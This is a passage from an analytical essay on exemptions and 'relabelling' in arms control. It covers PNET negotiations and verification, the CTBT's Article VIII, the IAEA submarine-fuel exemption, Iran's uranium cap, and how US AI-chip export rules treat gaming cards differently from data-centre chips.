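The United States considered accepting a limit above 150 kilotons. In *Instructions for the U.S. Delegation to the PNE Negotiations*, Kissinger (1975) told President Ford that Soviet planners wanted several hundred kilotons for each canal explosion, preferably 500. Kissinger proposed 150 but said the United States could reluctantly accept 250, with stricter inspection, if the Soviet side strongly insisted on more. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 297*, he informed the delegation that Ford preferred 150 and would in exchange allow groups of explosions totaling up to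 a megaton, which was essentially Iklé's trade.

The Soviet side accepted the approach in July 1975 but asked for a "limited number" of larger excavation shots, according to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt in *Instructions for the TTBT/PNE Delegation*. By the end of October it said three a year would be enough. The two sides could have negotiated special verification for each shot in a joint commission, which would in effect have given the United States a veto. This would have been an authorised exemption. Marcum thought most American agencies, and probably Congress, could accept something like it if no such explosion took place in the first five years.

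Morokhov then weakened his own case by privately telling an American official in London that engineers could dig the whole canal with explosions of 150 kilotons or less. He added that the Soviet Union would not need an exception for at least three years. Marcum, drawing on Plowshare's experience, also thought the limit would cause little economic loss. By early March 1976 the Soviet delegation had dropped the exceptions.

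The American record does not establish why Moscow accepted equal limits. The canal could evidently still be built under the limit, though at a higher cost. Iklé had predicted that Moscow would prefer equal limits because they meant fewer American inspectors and no rock samples that might reveal the design of a Soviet device. The Soviet side also got a promise of cooperation and a higher limit on the combined yield of group explosions. If civilian engineers had needed 500-kiloton explosions, equal limits would have been much harder to negotiate.

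The talks ended on 8 April 1976, eight days after the deadline. Ford and Brezhnev signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET) on 28 May. The State Department's *PNE Treaty*, a briefing paper for allied governments, says the two sides had tried hard to find a way to allow larger civilian explosions without providing military benefits, and had found none.

### How the PNET blocks relabelling

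Article III of the PNET, as reproduced in NTI's *PNE Treaty* (1976), prohibits any individual explosion above 150 kilotons. This provision does the most to prevent relabelling, because a government that calls a large weapons test a canal project gains no extra yield. The other side can object to a 400-kiloton explosion without proving its purpose. The treaty also limits the total yield of a group of nearly simultaneous explosions to 1,500 kilotons. It leaves the question of larger individual explosions to "an appropriate time to be agreed", but allowing them would require an amendment.

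The TTBT covers every explosion at the declared weapons test sites, and the PNET covers civilian explosions everywhere else. A government therefore cannot claim the civilian rules for a device it sets off at its test site. If engineers had blasted a second crater like Chagan's inside the Semipalatinsk site, the explosion would have counted as a weapons test. A government also cannot carry out an acknowledged weapons test outside its test sites, because the TTBT's protocol confines weapons tests to them. Either side could declare a new site, but it then had to hand over data on the site's boundaries and geology.

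The location of an explosion is much easier to establish than the intention behind it. Classifying explosions by location works here because the same yield limit applies inside and outside the test sites. Without that shared limit, a government could have exploded a 400-kiloton device by moving it outside a test site.

The PNET also forbids any explosion that "does not carry out a peaceful application". An agreed statement of 13 May 1976 excludes two activities from that term. The first is the development testing of nuclear explosives, which must take place at a weapons test site even when the explosive is meant for digging a canal. The United States had largely followed this practice under Plowshare. The second is the use of facilities, instruments or procedures "related only to" testing nuclear weapons or their effects.

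These exclusions address weapons tests relabelled as civilian explosions below 150 kilotons, which the yield limit doesn't prevent. They stop a laboratory from openly testing a new 100-kiloton design at a gas field, or from placing military equipment near a nuclear explosion used to dig a canal to see what survives. They are also the weakest part of the treaty, because they make the rules depend on purpose again, and the word "only" could allow instruments useful to both engineers and weapons designers.

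**Advance information.** Before every civilian explosion, whatever its size, the country carrying it out had to tell the other side its purpose, location, date and planned yield, the type of rock, and any features of the project that might affect the measurement of the yield or the confirmation of its purpose. Geology matters because the same yield produces different seismic signals in different rock. A stated purpose is easy to invent, but the other side could compare it with the location, the depth and what happened afterwards. The requirements increased with planned yield:

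| Planned total yield | Additional requirements |
|---|---|
| Any | The basic information, at least 90 days before workers start placing the explosives |
| Above 50 kilotons | Number, depth, spacing and yield of the explosives |
| Above 75 kilotons | Detailed geology of the site |
| Above 100 kilotons | Basic information 180 days ahead, a map and a list of facilities; observers if both governments think them appropriate |
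| Above 150 kilotons (groups only) | Observers by right, with instruments to measure each explosion |
| Above 500 kilotons (groups only) | A local network of seismometers as well, if the observers want one |

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had warned that a 300-kiloton explosion very near the surface might produce the seismic signal of a 150-kiloton one. The PNET's protocol also prevented this evasion by setting a minimum depth. The depth in metres had to be at least 30 times the 3.4th root of the yield in kilotons, or about 131 metres for 150 kilotons.

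Observers had a right to attend only when the total yield was above 150 kilotons, which meant only for group explosions. Distant instruments register a group as one large shock and cannot reliably show whether one charge exceeded the limit for a single explosion, so observers could lower a cable into each hole. As the shock wave crushed the cable, a recorder at the surface measured how fast the cable shortened, which gave the yield to within 20 to 30 percent. Observers could also inspect rock samples, watch workers place the explosives and check that the surroundings fitted the declared purpose.

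Observers could not look inside the canister that held the explosive or seek any information about the explosive's design. The cable could also pick up an electromagnetic pulse that revealed details of the device, so Soviet negotiators wanted its end as far from the explosive as possible. The protocol set the distance in metres between the cable's end and the bottom of the canister at three times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or 15 metres for a 125-kiloton charge, with a slightly larger multiple below 20 kilotons. Observers who brought their own instruments had to supply two identical sets. The host chose which set they would use and could keep the other for up to 30 days.

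For explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons, the United States had wanted observers whenever the verifying side asked for them. Negotiators considered raising the threshold for observers to 125 kilotons, but Scowcroft pointed out that the Soviet Union could then keep observers away from a 150-kiloton explosion by announcing a yield of 124. The final text requires both governments to agree to observers in this range, so the host can refuse them. Refusing would not entitle the host to a larger explosion, though it might make a small violation harder to measure.

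Under Article VIII of the PNET, neither side may terminate the treaty while the TTBT is in force. Without this rule, a government could have left the PNET, kept the benefits of the TTBT and carried out civilian explosions of any yield, because Article III of the TTBT excludes them from its limit. If the TTBT ends, either side may leave the PNET, since there is then no weapons limit for civilian explosions to undermine. The Soviet side had wanted a 15-year treaty with a looser link to the TTBT.

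### A 400-kiloton canal shot

Suppose that a weapons laboratory would like to know whether a new 400-kiloton design works, and that engineers are planning a canal.

In 1975 the government could have exploded the device as either a weapons test or a canal excavation. The TTBT's limit had not started, so a 400-kiloton weapons test was still legal. The canal shot might have been legally riskier, because an excavation explosion throws radioactive debris into the air and could have violated the 1963 treaty. If the TTBT's limit had already applied, with Article III and no PNET, the explosion would have been illegal inside the test site, at nearly three times the limit, but legal under the TTBT as a civilian explosion on the canal route. It would then have dug a stretch of canal for the engineers and also given the laboratory its result.

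By 1977 both governments had signed the two treaties and said they would observe the terms, but neither treaty was in force. The terms prohibited the 400-kiloton shot both at the test site and on the canal route. The engineers could still have fired three charges of about 133 kilotons each. Because the total would have exceeded 150 kilotons, American observers could have come to measure each one. The three charges would have moved a comparable amount of earth, probably at greater expense, but the laboratory would have learned nothing about its 400-kiloton design.

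Suppose the PNET had allowed 500 kilotons for civilian explosions, as Soviet planners preferred, while weapons tests stayed at 150. The 400-kiloton shot would then have been legal outside the test site. The agreed statement would have forbidden development testing there, but if the explosion really did dig a canal, observers would have struggled to show that it was also a weapons test. A fission limit of 0.2 kilotons, or one part in 2,000 of a 400-kiloton explosion, would have helped by ruling out ordinary weapon designs. But checking that limit would have depended on rock samples that the Soviet side was reluctant to give up, and a laboratory interested in very clean weapons would still have benefited.

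### Objections at the time

Some American officials thought that any treaty on civilian explosions would make such explosions respectable. Specialists on the Non-Proliferation Treaty feared that helping other countries to obtain explosions under its Article V would legitimise the Soviet programme and encourage others to follow India. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt considered this overstated. They believed that countries decide to build nuclear devices for political and security reasons, then use the civilian label as a pretext. They were probably right about motives, but a respectable pretext can still make it harder for other governments to object, and the PNET did contain an article promising cooperation on civilian explosions.

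According to the interagency study, India was already defending itself by arguing that the 1974 TTBT supported its view that developing a civilian explosive differed from developing a weapon. The equal limit of 1976 weakened this argument because the two superpowers had looked for a usable technical distinction and found none. India could still make the argument, though, because both treaties had a legal category called peaceful explosions. The best answer to India was that the PNET gave the superpowers no device they didn't already have, while a first civilian explosion gives a country the ability to make a bomb.

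Critics in Congress complained that 150 kilotons was too high a limit for weapons tests, and the PNET did not lower it. A designer could still learn from a civilian explosion of 100 or 150 kilotons, but could legally hold a test of that size at the weapons site with much better instruments, so there was little to gain from the civilian label. This argument is convincing for weapons design but weaker for other kinds of military information. The three suspicious Soviet explosions at Mangyshlak were all too small for observers under the PNET. Even if they were part of a search for a new test site, the treaty would have required only a declaration and some data.

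American weapons laboratories worried more about concealment. In one scenario, the Soviet Union would announce a group of 20 to 30 charges of about 20 kilotons each, make them all much smaller, and hide an explosion of around 300 kilotons among them. Scowcroft found this implausible because observers or satellites might notice the extra device, the instruments around it would have to be poor, and the Soviet Union would need to explain why so many proven explosives had failed at once.

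The PNET requires every explosion to comply with the 1963 treaty, and American officials believed that a large canal project could not. They decided to leave that problem to the Soviet side. The PNET therefore set detailed rules for group explosions, even though their most obvious use, digging canals, would probably have violated the 1963 treaty.

### Ratification in 1990

The Ford administration announced in May 1976 that it was submitting both treaties to the Senate. In August, after Soviet underground explosions in July, it sent Moscow a note stressing that the United States would observe both yield limits, according to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. But the Senate did not approve the treaties for another 14 years, largely because critics doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. The civilian label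 had little to do with the dispute, since the limit was the same for both kinds of explosion.

In 1990 the two governments replaced the protocols with stricter ones. The new PNET protocol, included in the State Department's *PNE Treaty* (1976), required 180 days' notice of any civilian explosion above 35 kilotons, after which the other side could decide whether to inspect. It also treated every underground nuclear explosion outside the national test sites as peaceful and subject to all of the PNET's rules. Both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last civilian explosion in 1988, so neither side ever used the PNET's inspection rights at a working project.

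## Nuclear exemptions after 1976: the comprehensive test ban, submarine fuel and the Iran deal

Civilian explosions continued after the equal limit of 1976. The Soviet Union carried out 75 of its 122 civilian explosions after signing the PNET, with yields between 0.01 and 103 kilotons. It used 44 of these either to map the Earth's crust with shock waves or to hollow out storage caverns in salt. The last explosion, on 6 September 1988, was a 7.5-kiloton mapping shot in northern Russia.

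Seven of the 75 may have been weapons tests. Soviet scientists set off these seven explosions, of 9 to 103 kilotons, between July 1976 and October 1979 in the salt at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea. Two decades later, the Russian atomic energy ministry had still not explained them. Nordyke suggests that the scientists may have been making chambers for breeding nuclear materials, testing weapons away from Semipalatinsk, or both. A set of similar chambers would not have needed such varied yields, and one of the seven explosions used two devices in the same hole. If these were weapons tests, they broke the rule that confined such tests to declared sites. But using Azgir did not let the scientists set off larger explosions, because all seven would have been legal at a declared site.

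### Why the civilian programmes ended

The American programme ended in 1977. Nordyke gives two reasons why industry lost interest in its gas wells. The public would not accept gas with any added radioactivity, even after engineers had cut the expected dose to less than 1 percent of natural background radiation. Potential sponsors also balked because the technique made economic sense only if companies blasted hundreds of wells over several decades.

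The Soviet programme was secret, so it did not have to win over the public, and the ministries for oil, gas and geology sponsored explosions well into the 1980s. Engineers used them to seal four runaway gas wells after every other Soviet method had failed, and a cavity made in 1973 took in more than 23 million cubic metres of factory waste over the next twenty years. But almost half of the salt cavities at two of the main sites failed, and water leaked into many of them. Planners eventually dropped the Pechora canal, partly because of environmental objections and partly because the crater from the Taiga trial slumped, which showed that much of the route was unsuitable. The programme formally ended in 1989, as part of Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on weapons tests. By then Soviet newspapers could write about the explosions, and people living near the sites were alarmed.

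Civilian explosions were easier to restrict partly because they had little economic value. In 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on banning all nuclear weapons tests. Morokhov again led the Soviet delegation and again wanted an exemption for civilian explosions. One evening he and his deputy informally asked the Americans to consider three arrangements: each country could use the other's devices, each could open its designs to the other, or the two could develop the devices together. The Americans paid little attention. Within two weeks, on 2 November 1977, Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would accept a moratorium on civilian explosions for as long as a test ban lasted.

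The talks then stalled over other issues, and the Soviet Union carried out 66 more civilian explosions. Soviet ministries evidently still wanted to use the programme that Brezhnev had offered to give up in return for a test ban. He might have found that offer much harder to make if a large industry had depended on the explosions.

### China's demand for a civilian exception

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. The aim was a yield limit of zero, which made a civilian exemption far more valuable than it had been under the PNET, when laboratories could still test weapons as large as the permitted civilian explosions. Under a total ban, designers could legally learn whether a new idea worked only from a civilian explosion.

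By 1994 no country was carrying out civilian nuclear explosions. The United States and Britain wanted to ban them along with weapons tests, France agreed, and Russia was willing to accept this. China had never shown much interest in the technology, but it demanded an exception. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that disarmament treaties should not hold back peaceful science, and that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a potentially useful technology. China proposed allowing only the five recognised nuclear powers to carry out such explosions, with strict approval procedures and international monitors on site.

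Johnson (2009) writes in *Unfinished Business* that most delegates first saw China's demand as a bargaining chip, but began to doubt this as China kept pressing it at the risk of its prestige. India then complicated matters by proposing to extend the right to any party that had already conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion, which would have added only India because of its 1974 test. Pakistan was close to China but opposed any exception because it did not want India to benefit militarily. Austria told the Conference on Disarmament that the ban had to cover civilian explosions because of their consequences for health and the environment.

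In February 1996 Russia and Iran each offered a compromise. Russia informally suggested a moratorium on civilian explosions until somebody could carry them out without any military benefit. Iran put forward a complete draft treaty that would let the parties approve a civilian explosion in exceptional circumstances by a four-fifths vote. Several delegations that had opposed an exception liked these ideas because they assumed that no request would ever meet the conditions, so the concession to China would have no practical effect.

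Campaigners and some non-nuclear governments argued that the exemption would be dangerous even if nobody could use it. A country would have to design a device before it could show that an explosion would have no military benefit, so weapons laboratories could present their design work as research for a future civilian request. Iran's draft also did not clearly restrict the right to the nuclear powers, so other countries might have claimed a right to do the same research, in conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of March 1996 these arguments had persuaded most delegations. Johnson gives campaigners much of the credit, though she reported on the talks for a group of British campaign organisations and may overstate their influence. The campaigners were right that an exemption can encourage relabelling at the research stage even if no government ever gets permission to use it.

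### The compromise in Article VIII

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, included no exemption for civilian explosions in the draft treaty he presented on 28 May 1996. Nine days later Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban, and on 18 June China proposed that every review conference should reconsider the matter. Canada offered to help China with the wording, although it had just told the Conference on Disarmament that it did not accept the concept of a peaceful nuclear explosion.

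The result is in Article VIII, which deals with reviews of the treaty. Article I bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. To get a civilian exception, a country would have to go through the following steps:

1. It asks a review conference to consider permitting underground civilian explosions. If nobody asks, the conference does not discuss them.
2. The conference decides by consensus that such explosions may be permitted.
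3. It prepares an amendment that "shall preclude any military benefits" of the explosions.
4. A separate amendment conference adopts the change, again by consensus.

A single country can block the process at step 2 or step 4, so a government cannot declare its own device peaceful, as Brazil and Argentina claimed they could under the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Johnson notes that the process is stricter than the test ban treaty's ordinary amendment procedure, and considers approval so unlikely that no laboratory could use the possibility to justify research. China could still say it had preserved the option of civilian explosions. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that a review conference "shall consider the possibility" of such explosions if any party asks, but does not mention the consensus rules.

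The CTBT opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and was still not in force on its thirtieth anniversary, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not one of the 44. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, lists the United States, Russia and China among the countries holding out, and notes that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Review conferences begin only after the treaty takes effect, so nobody has been able to use Article VIII. Until the treaty takes effect, the 150-kiloton limits of the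 TTBT and the PNET remain the yield limits in force between the United States and Russia.

### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on explosive devices by keeping account of the uranium and plutonium in countries without nuclear weapons, a system known as safeguards. But the treaty requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, and it does not ban non-explosive military uses, such as a submarine reactor. Italy and Germany raised this issue during the treaty negotiations in 1967 and 1968. They later helped to get an exemption for such uses, paragraph 14, into the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, according to InDepthNews. This exemption is the reverse of the one in the test-ban talks, because it lets a military use escape inspection while peaceful uses are monitored.

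A government that wants to use paragraph 14 must tell the IAEA about the planned activity and confirm that it has not already promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes. It must also confirm that none of the material will go into nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended. The government and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop and resume. The government must also keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.

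The IAEA must consent to this arrangement, but its consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Paragraph 14 is only partly an authorised exemption, because the IAEA can insist on good bookkeeping but cannot tell a country that it doesn't need a nuclear submarine. The exempt category is also vague. Most people take it to include ships, submarines, military spacecraft and reactors at remote bases, but InDepthNews points out that neither the IAEA's Board of Governors nor the treaty's review conferences have ever tested this interpretation.

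A country could withdraw uranium for a submarine and use it in a bomb. Inspectors normally look for missing material by measuring what is there and comparing it with the records. They cannot measure fuel inside a submarine at sea, and a reactor may keep the same fuel for decades.

**Australia.** Under the AUKUS partnership, Britain and the United States plan to provide Australia with submarines that run on weapons-grade uranium. A critical paper that the IAEA circulated to its members puts the amount at 4 tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear devices at 25 kilograms each. Australia says it will follow the article of its safeguards agreement that corresponds to paragraph 14, and the rules that give inspectors wider access (IAEA 2024). The partners plan to deliver the reactors as sealed units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme. To make a bomb, Australia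 would have to cut open a reactor and extract the uranium, which its partners would probably notice.

Brazil is building its own submarine and intends to fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which cannot be made into a bomb without further enrichment. Article 13 of its safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" instead of suspending safeguards. The IAEA (2024) records Brazil's assurance that it will not use the material for explosives while these procedures apply. The critical paper on AUKUS treats home-built programmes with low-enriched fuel as fundamentally different from Australia's. The fuel is less dangerous, but Brazil has its own enrichment plants, which Australia lacks. A country with that technology could in principle enrich withdrawn fuel further in secret.

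The AUKUS governments have a good legal case. The UK's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) argues that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty foresaw nuclear-powered ships, and that the IAEA may negotiate confidentially with each country. The UK's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) adds that the treaty allows countries to supply highly enriched uranium for such ships. But a legal use can still be hard to monitor. Rauf's *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026) calls the exemption a critical weakness that Australia and Brazil are about to exploit. South Korea also began seeking nuclear submarines in late 2025.

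China wants all IAEA members to discuss how paragraph 14 should work, and in April 2025 it held a workshop on AUKUS that drew representatives of 33 member states, according to a document circulated by the IAEA. The AUKUS partners reply that such a discussion would politicise a technical negotiation. They were still answering objections at the Board of Governors in March 2026, in a statement reprinted in CND Salisbury's *Australia submarines* (2026). Neither Australia nor Brazil appears to have concluded its arrangement.

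### Iran's 300-kilogram cap

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six world powers agreed in 2015, capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years. That weight is for uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into enrichment centrifuges, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes very roughly a tonne of this gas, so the cap was meant to keep Iran well short of that amount.

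A Joint Commission of Iran and the other parties could exempt material from the cap. Albright (2016), in *Update on Iran's Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium*, says these exemptions were meant for making reactor fuel in the future. He warned in May 2016 that Iran might be trying to get one for old stock that it should have shipped abroad or diluted by 16 January 2016, when the main limits took effect.

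*JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker 2016) reported in September 2016 that the commission had secretly granted exemptions before that date. According to the Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy*, some uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, contained in low-level nuclear waste, did not count toward the 300 kilograms. The commission also disregarded some uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which the deal restricted separately, because it was in "lab contaminant". Albright and Stricker reported further concessions on heavy water and on hot cells, the shielded rooms in which technicians handle radioactive material. The governments did not publish the exempted amounts at the time, so outsiders could not calculate whether Iran's total stock exceeded 300 kilograms, or by how much.

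The US government denied that Iran had broken the limit. An official quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions* said that Iran had never had more than 300 kilograms and that the IAEA had verified its compliance. State Department spokesman John Kirby said the limits applied to "usable" uranium, which Iran could enrich further. The Institute for Science and International Security's *In Response to Reactions over Our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* replied that this argument might or might not be defensible, and that officials had privately called the decisions exemptions. The original report relied on unnamed officials, and Reuters could not independently confirm it, according to The Forward's *U.S. Made 'Secret' Concessions To Secure Iran Nuclear Deal*.

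Both sides may have been right about the facts. If unusable uranium never counted toward the limit, Iran could have complied while owning more than 300 kilograms in total. It is reasonable not to count uranium that nobody can recover from waste, since it can't help build a bomb. But whether uranium is recoverable depends on how much effort a country will put into extracting it. Outside experts could have judged this if the amounts and chemical forms had been published. Keeping them secret made a possibly harmless decision look like a concession, and would also have hidden a more harmful decision.

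The deal collapsed for other reasons. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran openly exceeded the cap in July 2019. It later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and in September the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted came back into force.

### Who decides and what inspectors can see

| | Civilian explosions under the CTBT | Submarine fuel | Iran's uranium in waste |
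|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All parties, by consensus, at two conferences | The country itself; the IAEA agrees only to procedures | A commission that included Iran and its rivals |
| What outsiders can observe | The explosion and its approximate yield, but not what designers learn | Declared amounts, but not the fuel at sea | The amount and chemical form, if inspectors take samples |
| Used to gain a capped capability | No, because the treaty is not in force | No known case | No public evidence |

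The submarine exemption looks the most vulnerable to relabelling, because the country decides for itself that it needs the fuel and inspectors cannot check the material while the submarine is in service. The Iranian exemption had a firmer basis despite the secrecy, because it depended on a physical property that inspectors could measure, and countries with strong reasons to distrust Iran had to approve it. The CTBT's clause is the hardest to abuse, but it would be almost as hard to use honestly. This matters little for civilian explosions, since hardly anyone wants them.

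The lack of known abuse is weak evidence that these exemptions are safe. Nobody can yet use the CTBT's clause, the Iranian cap lasted only a few years, and no country appears to have withdrawn submarine fuel from safeguards under paragraph 14. Australia's and Brazil's arrangements will be the first test of that paragraph, and South Korea will probably expect similar terms.

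## Chip export rules since 2022: data-centre chips and consumer chips

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The limits apply to individual chips rather than to training runs, so they cap compute only indirectly, by forcing buyers who can't get the best chips to use a larger number of weaker ones. Since 2023 the rules have also been stricter for data-centre chips than for consumer chips. Buyers in China have used gaming cards for AI work, though probably not on a scale that mattered much for the largest models.

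### The 2022 limit and the chips redesigned to meet it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip sold to China needed a licence if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and reach a score of 4,800 for processing power. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by bits makes different precisions comparable, because a chip typically does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

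Most chips below the thresholds remained easy to sell. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes a lower category, starting at 8 trillion operations or 150 gigabytes a second, that carried only anti-terrorism controls, which do not restrict ordinary sales to China.

The 2022 rule needed no exemption for gaming cards because it covered only chips with fast links to other chips. Data-centre chips have these links because training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly. Gaming cards mostly don't have them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month the rule was issued, was above the arithmetic threshold but could exchange only about 64 gigabytes a second, so the rule didn't cover it.

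However, Nvidia could easily slow the links on its data-centre chips. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for China, a version of its A100 with the link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in March 2023, with 400 instead of the H100's 900. Both kept the AI arithmetic speed of the originals. Nvidia sold them openly as data-centre chips, and they were slower on one of the two measures, so this was redesign rather than relabelling. The chips still gave Chinese developers very capable hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

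### The 2023 formulas and the consumer exemption

BIS concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training as those inside them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore set new thresholds that ignore the speed of the links. They use two quantities:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
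- Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Manufacturers usually count each step as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length, at whichever precision gives the highest result. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from getting around the limit with many small data-centre chips that together matched a restricted one.

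The thresholds differ according to whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. For a sale to China, the 2023 rule worked as follows:

| Chip's performance | Data-centre chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Advance notice to BIS |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,799, density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Exempt |
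| TPP of 2,400 to 4,799 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 to 2,399 with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS | Exempt |
| Anything weaker | Not covered | Not covered |

These exemptions apply only to this one entry on the US control list. Other entries, and rules on military buyers, may still apply.

To stay below all the density thresholds, a data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, while the largest single die that standard equipment can make is under 900. A consumer chip can have the same TPP at any density. In practice, consumer chips therefore have a separate and much higher threshold.

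### Why BIS spared gaming chips

BIS wrote that the exemption was meant to keep the wider controls from covering more and more non-data-centre chips. Consumer chips get faster with each generation, so a fixed limit designed for AI hardware would eventually have covered ordinary graphics cards. BIS had also promised not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. It asked the public how to refine the thresholds to exclude more chips of no concern for large-scale training.

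There is a reasonable case for a consumer category, but its definition is harder to defend. The rule defines the category by how the manufacturer designs and markets the chip, whereas Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes it as permitting exports "for consumer applications". The buyer's application is not part of the definition, although the notice procedure does exclude military uses and users. Elsewhere in the 2023 rule, BIS complained that China's policy of merging military and civilian industry had made purely civilian transactions hard to identify, which is a good reason to classify chips by something other than their declared use. A chip's marketing is easier to check than a buyer's intentions, but it is little guide to what happens to a card after the sale.

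### The same silicon under two labels

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card and its L40S data-centre card use the same type of die, 608.5 square millimetres in area. In Nvidia's specifications, the 4090 performs 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the L40S 733 trillion, without the higher figures that both reach by skipping zeros. The calculation is:

- RTX 4090: 660.6 × 8 gives a TPP of about 5,285, and a density of 8.7.
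- L40S: 733 × 8 gives a TPP of 5,864, and a density of 9.6.

Under the 2023 rule, a company that wanted to sell the L40S to a Chinese customer needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. To sell the 4090, the company needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to object. One notice could cover several shipments under the same order. BIS didn't require notice when a card was transferred within China, so it could learn who first bought a card but not who ended up with it.

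In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D, a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. Nvidia could export this card freely, without even giving notice. If it had marketed an identical card for data centres, the card's performance density of 7.7 would have put it in the strictest category, and an export licence would probably have been refused.

Nvidia made the 4090 D by disabling part of the chip to bring its TPP below 4,800. It did the same with the RTX 5090 D of January 2025, whose TPP works out to 4,750. Selling these cards to gamers complies with the rule. Relabelling begins when a buyer installs them in a server for AI work, and nobody has to lie, since Nvidia did design and market them for games. Nvidia's software licence has largely forbidden the use of its gaming cards in data centres since 2017, but the licence is a private contract that Nvidia wrote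 partly to protect sales of its more expensive cards.

### How much AI capacity gaming cards supplied

Gaming cards did reach AI users. Just before the 2023 rule took effect, some Chinese sellers were asking several times the 4090's list price of 12,999 yuan. In November 2023, Chinese workshops were reported to be taking apart thousands of 4090s and fitting slimmer coolers so that the cards could sit side by side in servers. Later, workshops doubled the card's memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes, which makes little difference to games but lets the card hold a larger AI model. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvaged parts from dead boards of banned cards and modified them by hand. Many of the 4090s in this trade had presumably entered China legally before November 2023, while others were smuggled in, which involves concealing the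 cards rather than relabelling them.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of these cards. If 100,000 RTX 4090 Ds went into AI servers (a generous guess if the reports of "thousands" are typical), their combined TPP would be about 470 million. The H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed to fall just outside the 2023 thresholds, has a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. If each cost about 100,000 yuan, as Chinese distributors were charging in 2024, that would be roughly 330,000 chips with a combined TPP of 790 million. The gaming cards would then have supplied about 60 percent as much raw processing performance as the H20s that Nvidia sold openly in that one quarter.

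TPP also overstates how useful gaming cards are for training. Nvidia halves their speed when they add numbers at the higher precision that training usually requires, so the 4090 trains at less than half the speed of the L40S, despite a similar TPP. The 4090 also lacks the fast links between chips that large training runs depend on. By TPP, about 6,900 RTX 4090 Ds would match DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, and they would have cost 90 million yuan (about $12.5 million) at list price. If gaming cards had been a good substitute, Chinese developers could have bought that much computing power cheaply and legally.

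Prices are probably the best evidence that the consumer route mattered little for the largest models. Chinese companies paid over seven times as much for an H20 as for a 4090 D, although the H20 has half the TPP. They evidently wanted its 96 gigabytes of fast memory and its links to other chips. Black-market buyers show the same preference. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips had surged to $2.8 million.

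Gaming cards were probably more useful to universities, small companies and anyone running a finished model that fits on one or a few cards, because this work needs less communication between chips. They may also have become more attractive as access to data-centre chips tightened. Downing named renting abroad and buying compliant cards as China's two routes to Nvidia computing in November 2026, and said both were running short.

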